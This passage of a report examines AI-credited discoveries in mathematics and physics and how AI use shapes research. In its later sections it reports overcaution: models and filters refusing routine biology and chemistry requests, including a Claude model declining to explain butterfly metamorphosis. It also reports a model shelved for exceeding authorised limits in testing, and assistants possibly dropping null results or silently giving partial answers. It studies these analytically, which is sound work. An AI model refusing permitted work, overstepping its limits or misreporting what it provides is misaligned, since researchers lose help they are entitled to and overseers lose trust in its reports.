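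The result would apply to preference training, not to alignment as a goal. To test the goal, researchers would need to train another copy of the base model by other means to be accurate, admit uncertainty and stay within set limits, then check that it did. If that copy rediscovered as much as the base model, behaving well would not have kept it from making any of these discoveries.

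## Discoveries credited to deployed and unreleased models

Models trained on old text are too weak to rediscover relativity, but companies now credit modern models with previously unpublished results. In autumn 2026, these included solutions to two of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. A real discovery avoids the main weakness of the rediscovery tests, because a model cannot recall an answer that does not yet exist. However, a claimed discovery may be wrong or already published, or people may have supplied the idea and left the model to work out the details.

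### Erdős problems and program search

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which ones people have solved. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several that the site listed as open. Bloom replied that "open" only meant he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers. This was useful, since the papers were hard to find, but the mathematicians who wrote them had made the discoveries.

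Other claims have better evidence. Google DeepMind and others have supported solutions to open problems with formal checking, in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Lean FRO, which develops the Lean programming language used for such checking, reported in January 2026 that people and AI systems working together had proved previously open Erdős problems. The division of labour varies. Lean's creator, de Moura, describes a case in which the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon resolved an Erdős prize problem and ChatGPT wrote the formal proof.

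Lists of successes do not show how often a model fails. In a run with a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 open Erdős problems in a set from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mathematicians had left these problems unsolved, so a success rate of 3% is better than it may sound.

AlphaEvolve, a search system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the system builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. As with FunSearch, people have to define the score, and the search continues mostly because the surrounding software keeps prompting the model.

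### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced that it can. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out as it speeds up. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and its total energy stays finite.

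The work began on 1 September, after OpenAI heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved elsewhere. OpenAI set agents to work on all the open ones. The agents were copies of an unreleased model that could run programs, message one another and read a stored copy of the internet. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it.

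A group of nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches and used Codex, its programming assistant, to pool their most useful insights. The successful group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

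People chose the problem, told different groups to argue for opposite answers, decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes and had the groups share ideas. OpenAI's account does not describe anyone supplying a mathematical step during the run. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI is the paper's author, although the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

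The larger human contribution came earlier. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the proof relies heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most researchers were looking for such breakdowns, called singularities, with computer simulations whose errors they could bound. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that doesn't use computers. It combines an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into a new solution that breaks down. By 2023 the pair had made this work for a version of the Euler equations. But combining the layers made the outside force rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

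The missing step was to find layers that produced a breakdown while keeping the force smooth. OpenAI's system appears to have found them. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

On Boden's account of creativity, this looks like exploration, because the system extended a style of argument that two people had invented. It is still a real discovery, and because the successful approach was unusual, it is also some evidence against the idea that a model will only follow the majority of a field. But with so many agents explicitly encouraged to vary their approaches, it would be surprising if none had tried it.

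### Who deserves the credit

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved several closely related problems. They had used various AI models, including OpenAI's, and by 22 August Lean had verified their proof for the Euler equations. Buckmaster described the first machine-written proof Alpöge sent him as the most horrendous he had ever read. Word of their progress started the rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort.

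Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had gained access to this work. OpenAI denies this. The company acknowledges that the pair came first on the Euler problem with an outside force, and notes that its own Euler result covers the case without one. It also says that nobody looked at any particular user's data, but that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

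This uncertainty affects the strength of the evidence as well as the credit. If the model had learned something from the pair's conversations, the Navier–Stokes theorem would still be new, but it would be weaker evidence that the model could find such a proof by itself. A misdated volume in a historical training set creates much the same problem, but here the possible leak is in private conversations that outsiders cannot search.

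More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, they warned that AI companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. "Misalignment" here refers mainly to the companies' aims. The complaint does not show that the model was misaligned with OpenAI, because a model could do exactly what its developers intended and still serve mathematicians badly.

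### What the Lean check covers

The formal check gives good reason to believe the Navier–Stokes theorem, but it provides much less support for the paper that explains it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how the two can come apart. They start with the claim that the polynomial

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked for the same argument in Lean. That factorisation gives −1 at $x = 0$, where the polynomial is actually 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof using the right factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The check succeeded because the claim was true and the new proof was sound, but the proof the model had been given was still wrong.

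Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One concerns a lemma about a smooth function $F$ and the solution $N^{-1}F$ of an auxiliary equation. The paper and the Lean code give these bounds:

$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

Each side measures the largest value of a function and its derivatives, up to the order shown. The paper claims to bound $m$ derivatives of the solution using $m+4$ derivatives of $F$, while the code needs $m+5$. The code therefore proves a weaker result, by a slightly different argument. The paper and the code also differ in a bound on the fluid's pressure and in how they prove it.

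Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and nothing above shows that it is. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The difference between the Lean proof and the written one matters for discovery because other mathematicians will learn from the written ideas, which nobody has yet confirmed are sound throughout.

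Lean itself can also contain mistakes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a sham proof appear checked in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Running a proof through several independent checkers reduces this risk. Mathematicians did this two months later for an even more famous problem.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results from one of its internal models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If each group answered one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of them. If its failures took as long as its successes, each group of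 results took about as much computing as 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, including the failed attempts.

These figures are rough, because a group may cover several problems and some results are only partial progress. They also come from the company itself. But they make this release more informative than most claims of discovery, which omit unsuccessful attempts.

The release is also better evidence than the Navier–Stokes proof of what a model can do without an elaborate search. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. If so, people contributed little beyond choosing and stating the problem. However, Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem, though its own advisory group had recommended disclosing both. Andrew Sutherland,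 a mathematician at MIT, advised treating claims about single prompts as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results.

Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI has said it will add more. Mathematicians must check the rest by reading them. A Lean proof also does not establish that a result is new, as the Erdős episode of 2025 showed, so each of the hundreds of papers needs a literature search. Some of the results would be major if they hold up. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that a person who had found the release's result related to the Riemann hypothesis would have won an instant Fields Medal.

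On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about rotating an infinitely thin needle within as little space as possible, to any number of dimensions. Another claims to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Computer scientists had long assumed the hypothesis was true, so a correct disproof would be a good answer to Wolf's complaint about yes-men. OpenAI published the model's output for both, and experts have begun to examine it.

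The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI says its model proved that the theory is mathematically sound, which is part of another Millennium problem. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it, so outsiders cannot yet assess the claim.

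### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing, and the hypothesis would mean that they stray as little as possible.

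The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. The statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that exact statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different languages accepted an exported copy. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. These checks address both malicious code and the kind of bug that Trail of Bits found.

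Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

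Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so any originality is in the proof. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that a proof would probably require a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes him and predicts that mathematicians will spend months looking for the insights in the code. If they find what Tao expected, it would be strong evidence that a person and a model working together can go beyond exploration, though they would still have to work out whether the person or the model had the idea.

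There may also be a second proof. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it is correct, a person solved the problem unaided at about the same time, but Alpöge and Claude's proof would be just as new if the two arguments differ.

Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper on Navier–Stokes on 20 November. They claim that a fluid can break down with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that they have not yet released. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team has checked the claim.

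### Gravity and enzymes

Physics has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI, posted an 83-page preprint that claims to give a quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have sought one for about a century, because general relativity and quantum mechanics are hard to reconcile. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, reports that GPT-6 Astra helped with several calculations and proofs over months of work, using about 400 million tokens.

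Chandrasekaran described his way of working in October. As Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) summarises it, the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether the answers matter, while the agents carry out calculations, explore alternatives and revise arguments. He also stressed that humans must judge whether a result is legitimate once the work goes beyond what formal tools can verify.

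Other physicists were mostly unconvinced. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, argues that the paper does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. The paper uses canonical quantisation, which starts from the classical theory and turns its variables into quantum ones. An early form of this approach stalled in the 1980s. The paper avoids some of the old difficulties by first solving part of the theory classically, which Oppenheim thinks is sound. But there is more than one way to do this, and the choice will almost certainly affect the resulting quantum theory. The paper also takes the central symmetry of general relativity as an axiom, without showing that any theory satisfies its axioms.

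Oppenheim asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to the approach and check the paper against each. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not verify every detail of their assessment, and he is not a neutral referee, because he works on a rival theory. But his main objections are specific enough for other physicists to check.

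Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* collects other replies. Peter Woit of Columbia University dismissed the paper as worthless and a publicity stunt for OpenAI. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer found no testable hypotheses in it and thought it overlapped with many published ideas. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri pointed out that it contained work that would once have taken years.

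If these critics are right, the preprint is the kind of plausible but weak research that Demski warned about. That wouldn't show that the model's training made the preprint conventional, because a physicist chose the old framework and GPT-6 Astra did what he asked. An assistant that was better at disagreeing might have told him that the main obstacles remained, as the Claude agents told Oppenheim. But Oppenheim had asked for obstacles, so the different requests may explain the different responses.

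In biology, the main dispute is over how much people contributed. Reuters reported that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, some of what looked new in Claude's answer may have come from the group's unpublished work. The same doubt arose in 2025 about a hypothesis on drug-resistant bacteria from Google's AI co-scientist.

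### Whole research projects

A few systems attempt every stage of research. The AI Scientist, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI and described in *Nature* in 2026, produces machine learning papers from the first idea to the finished text. In 2025 Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop. One scored well enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers. Workshops have lower standards than main conferences, and reviewers can miss borrowed ideas. Gupta and Pruthi's experts traced such ideas in three papers from an earlier version of the system.

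Kirgis and colleagues used stricter judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome.

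The authors knew their subjects well enough to notice faults that a workshop reviewer might miss, although they may have preferred their own answers. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, but the outcome resembles that of the execution study by Si and colleagues, in which machine-written ideas lost their advantage once people carried them out. In both cases the difficulty was deciding what was worth doing and whether it had worked, judgments that running a proof checker does not require.

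### How the cases compare

| Case | Is it correct? | Is it new? | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Erdős problems, 2025 | Yes | No, the answers were in the literature | The solutions themselves |
| OpenAI on Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Lean supports the theorem, but the written proof needs review | Yes | The underlying method, the choice of problem and guidance of the search |
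| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Many have Lean proofs | Experts are still assessing them | Reportedly little beyond the problem |
| OpenAI on Yang–Mills | Unknown, since the proof is withheld | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alpöge and Claude on the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, several checkers agree | Yes, with a rival human draft under review | The approach |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster on Navier–Stokes, November 2026 | Not yet checked by outsiders | Yes, if correct | Unclear |
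| Chandrasekaran and GPT-6 Astra on quantum gravity | Not established | Disputed | The question, assumptions and judgement |
| Claude on the enzyme system | Depends on laboratory evidence | Anthropic calls it novel | Four years of research, according to the Copenhagen group |
| Agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues | The original authors rejected both results | Not established | The research questions |

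The best-supported results are all in mathematics. This fits Sutton's view that discovery requires a reliable way to evaluate a system's output. It may also reflect how quickly each field can confirm a claim. Volunteers certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, while a biological discovery from the same week could take years to confirm. Mathematics will therefore be overrepresented among confirmed discoveries even if models are equally inventive elsewhere.

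### Discovery and the models' training

Models have now proved open conjectures, which meets the standard Cole Wyeth set in 2025. Some were assistants that had undergone preference and safety training, including GPT-6 Astra, which solved two of Epoch's Erdős problems. Models can therefore still produce new results after such training, at least where a computer can check them.

Preference training could still make discoveries rarer. None of these projects gave the same problems to a base model, so nobody knows whether the assistants would have done better or worse without that training. An assistant that solves 3% of a set of open problems might have solved 6% without it if its ideas had been more varied, or it might have solved none, because a base model often fails to follow a long argument through.

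OpenAI's most impressive results are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI had been training the Navier–Stokes model only since 28 August, and replaced it with a further trained version while the agents were working. In its account, OpenAI does not say how much preference or safety training either version had received. If they had received very little, the proof would be compatible with the view that such training narrows a model's ideas. Alpöge works at Anthropic, so he may also have used a version of Claude that differs from the public one.

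A large search can also hide narrowing. If a model tries the right approach only once in 5,000 attempts, 10,000 independent attempts have an 86% chance of including it at least once. A scientist who asks the same model ten times has a 0.2% chance of seeing it. OpenAI's agents shared ideas and so were not independent, but the company also gave them different instructions, which would have added variety. Thousands of agents can therefore make a discovery even if the model they run on seems thoroughly conventional to any one user. If outsiders can replicate the October results with single prompts, that will be much better evidence that the model itself is not narrow.

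People also chose the question in almost every case. Wolf complained partly that AI systems do not question accepted views, and disproving a hypothesis on request doesn't show that a model would have questioned it unprompted. This hardly matters to a scientist who already has a good question.

Strong research ability does not guarantee alignment, so none of these discoveries shows that the system behind it was aligned. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to one of the models credited here, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

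## Effects of wide use on research topics and refused requests

AI's effect on science depends more on how thousands of ordinary researchers use it than on a few celebrated proofs. Two large studies of published papers suggest that research involving AI covers a narrower range of topics, but neither can link this to alignment training. Safety training and filters affect research more directly, because they sometimes block legitimate research requests.

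### Topics in 41 million papers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods instead of applying them. A classifier used titles and abstracts to identify 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI, and its results mostly agreed with the judgments of human experts.

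Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. This may be because more productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they concede that they cannot fully establish that AI use caused it.

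To measure the range of topics, they computed an embedding, $p_i$, for each paper, which places papers on similar subjects close together. They then drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the centre $c$ of each sample, and measured the distance from the centre to the most remote paper:

$$\text{knowledge extent} = \max_i \|p_i - c\|$$

After 1,000 repetitions, the median was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. This measure depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure that uses the whole distribution.

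The 4.63% figure is the difference between AI papers and other papers, and does not show a decline over time. AI papers are under 1% of the total, so science as a whole could still cover as many topics as before. The range of topics would shrink if researchers who took up AI dropped other topics and nobody else pursued them, but the comparison does not test whether this happens.

Hao and colleagues also report 22% less "follow-on engagement" around AI papers. This measures how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite one another. If $n$ papers cite a work and $k$ pairs of them are linked by a citation, engagement is

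$$\frac{2k}{n(n-1)}$$

Ten papers that cite the same earlier paper form 45 pairs. If one paper cited the other in 9 of those pairs when the earlier paper was an ordinary one, the same would be true of about 7 pairs when it was an AI paper. Hao and colleagues argue that researchers gather around a popular result without building on one another's work, and so sometimes duplicate that work. However, the papers citing a given AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those citing an ordinary paper. An AI paper therefore does not seem to lead to narrower research. The concentration comes from many AI papers starting from the same topics.

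### Null claims and topics after ChatGPT

Bao and colleagues, who surveyed scientists about machine-written hypotheses, also analysed 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 to see whether papers had become less likely to report that something had no effect. They ran their program for recognising null hypotheses on every sentence of each abstract and counted the papers in which it found none.

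On average, 74% of medical papers and 77% of social science papers contained no null claim. The share of such papers had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, perhaps because journals and researchers had begun to take unreported null results more seriously. It then rose sharply in both fields, and medicine's share overtook that of social science. Bao and colleagues say the rise undid a decade of progress.

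AI probably had not changed the hypotheses in most of the early papers, because many medical studies take years and much of what appeared in 2023 must have begun before ChatGPT existed. AI could have changed the writing much sooner. The program relies on wording such as "no effect", so it might miss a null result if an assistant, while polishing an abstract, replaced "had no effect on survival" with "survival was comparable". An assistant might also leave a null result out of an abstract to make the paper sound more exciting. Checking the full text of a sample of papers would help distinguish these explanations.

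Bao and colleagues used a similar map of papers but measured the spread of topics by the average distance from the centre instead of the largest, which makes the result less dependent on outliers. After ChatGPT's release, the centre of each field moved away from its 2010 position faster than before, especially in medicine. The spread of topics grew at first, then contracted in medicine. Bao and colleagues compared different years, without a comparison group of similar scientists who lacked access to language models. Much medical research also shifted to COVID-19 during the pandemic and then away from it, which could have affected both measures.

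Bao and colleagues also simulated a field in which each study's estimate combines the true effect, a bias shared by all studies and its own error. More AI use meant more studies, but also more shared bias and fewer published null results. Accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.76 when AI did not suppress null results and 0.47 when it did. Because the simulation assumes these harms, it is not evidence that they are real, only of how much they could matter if they are.

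### Why alignment training may not be the cause

Much of the AI in the *Nature* study had no alignment training, such as training to please raters or refuse requests. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which often analyse images. Large language models were common only in the last few years of the data. Hao and colleagues found broadly similar patterns before and after chat assistants arrived, so the narrowing of topics apparently doesn't require preference training.

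Data availability is a more likely cause. Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost no relation to how much researchers used AI to study it, while topics with plenty of data saw more AI use. For example, a biologist with a million labelled images has a more obvious use for a neural network than one studying how life began, who has far less data.

Pressure to publish could have the same effect. In Persuasion, the neuroscientist Tim Requarth argues that grant success rates of around 10% and promotions based on paper counts push scientists towards safe projects, and that AI lets them finish more of these. He cites a study of over two million preprints in which scientists who used language models posted 36% to 60% more manuscripts. If users chose familiar projects, AI could narrow science even without being biased towards familiar ideas itself.

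Both studies identify AI papers from titles and abstracts, so they miss the use that matters most here. A chemist who asks an assistant for a hypothesis and never mentions it counts as a non-user. If assistants from different companies suggest similar ideas, as some experiments indicate, thousands of such conversations could narrow a field without the effect appearing in these data. The two studies are also not fully independent, since they share an author and the program that detects AI use.

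Not all the evidence suggests that AI makes research conventional. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) found that papers using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and received more citations in both the short and long term. The results varied with how researchers used AI, and those for object novelty and citations were strongest where researchers adapted it to their field. These findings are compatible with a narrower range of topics, because many papers can each contain something new while addressing the same few problems.

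A trial could directly test whether alignment training affects which projects scientists choose. Researchers would randomly give some laboratories an ordinary assistant and others a version with less preference training, then compare the laboratories' projects. The trial would need to run for years, and the less trained version would have to be good enough for scientists to keep using it.

### How legitimate requests get blocked

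Besides using safety training, many companies run a separate filter that can block a request before the model responds. Both the training and the filter work mostly from the text of the request, and harmless and harmful requests can look much the same. For example, a method for finding flaws in software is useful both to someone repairing it and to someone attacking it. Research on a virus raises the same problem.

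Refusals also affect chemistry. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test with questions about controlled substances, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of prompts and a Mistral model tried to answer all of them.

For their own test, they wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts, with each set asking for the same kind of work on different targets. In one set, the targets were a human protein (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline) and a bacterial toxin (dual-use, meaning that the knowledge could serve both good and harmful ends). In May 2026, refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. These rates cover all three kinds of prompt, so they don't measure wrongful refusals alone, but they show how much a biologist's experience depends on the choice of model.

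A low refusal rate is not necessarily better, so Weidener and colleagues also used Youden's J:

$$J = \text{share of risky prompts refused} - \text{share of harmless prompts refused}$$

A model that refused either everything or nothing would score 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests, so a developer can make a model more restrictive without making it safer.

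The company that provided a model predicted refusals much better than its country did. Anthropic's models had about 21 times the odds of refusing, though with so few models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 78. They gave the same reason for almost all of their refusals. Changing the general instructions at the start of the conversation moved their refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for the three other companies' models in that check. Weidener and colleagues think that many of Anthropic's refusals came from the system around the model rather than the model's own judgement of each case.

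LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. With GPT-5.5, a filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%.

Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. This is partly because the experts who wrote the hazardous tasks avoided obvious warning words, while the routine tasks often contained words like "pathogen". But someone with bad intentions would avoid those words too. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that both kinds of refusal depend on vocabulary.

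LatchBio then asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok caught 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks this way, up from 13%. But in one set-up, GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine research tasks.

Refusals do more damage in long projects, where one refusal can block all later steps. If an agent had a 10% chance of refusing each step, independently of the others, it would finish a ten-step project about 35% of the time.

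### What developers and users report

In July 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would not explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026), a notice in the product described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now" and warned that they might flag safe work in coding, security or biology.

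When Fable 5's filter flags a request, a weaker model answers instead. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that at launch this happened to almost all biology questions, and that Anthropic later said an update had cut these cases by about 85%. That figure combines harmless questions with any that deserved caution, so it does not give the rate of wrongful refusals before or after the update.

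The problem persisted in September. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test with one question about removing human cells from clinical samples, which makes microbial DNA easier to detect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. One question is too little evidence to show how often Opus 5.5 refuses, but in this case a determined user could have got the answer from another model.

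### Access for vetted researchers

Whether a refusal is wrong can depend on who is asking. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tests 52 models with prompts grouped by who should get an answer. It has 144 harmless prompts that models should answer for anyone, 149 dual-use prompts that they should answer for verified researchers but not for the public, and another set that they should refuse for everyone.

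Companies have begun to offer this kind of access. On 16 April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research that performs much better than its public models on work such as designing experiments. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, which relays reporting by TIME, says that only "qualified customers" can use it, through a trusted access programme. OpenAI decides who qualifies, and says the programme lets it release stronger systems to verified users sooner. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Its Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards removed.

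Some of the people affected accept the limits. James Diggans, who works on biosecurity at the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, called them frustrating but the right decision. Others have trouble getting access. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an immunology student with a personal account paid for by a university department complained of being limited in half of their work. This is one person's account, but a company can check a large laboratory more easily than a student, a small start-up or a researcher in a country it knows little about, so vetting may concentrate the best tools in institutions that already have the most resources.

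### Blocked subjects and unoriginal ideas

Refusals limit the subjects a model will help with, which is a different problem from a loss of originality. People who are refused help know it and can look elsewhere, but those who receive a conventional hypothesis may never learn that the model could have produced a better one. Developers can also remove a filter without retraining the model, as the pairing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows, whereas restoring lost variety may require different prompts or training.

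How a refusal bears on alignment also depends on what the model's overseers intended. If a company decides that the public should not get help with certain toxins, a model that refuses is doing what its overseers intend, even if this slows some useful research. If the same model refuses to explain metamorphosis and nobody wanted that, the safeguard is not working as intended. Fable 5's early refusals fell in between, because Anthropic did not object to the questions but chose to accept many false alarms.

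A scientist could mistake a safety limit for a lack of ideas if a model gives a cautious partial answer that omits the most useful step without indicating that anything is missing. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models sometimes hedged but still helped with dual-use prompts.

Researchers who compare models' originality can also mistake refusals for a lack of original ideas. Suppose a base model and an assistant each receive ten questions about viruses, and the assistant refuses four for biosecurity reasons. The assistant will produce 40% fewer hypotheses even if those it does produce are just as original. Researchers can avoid this mistake by counting refusals separately and comparing ideas only on questions that both models answered.
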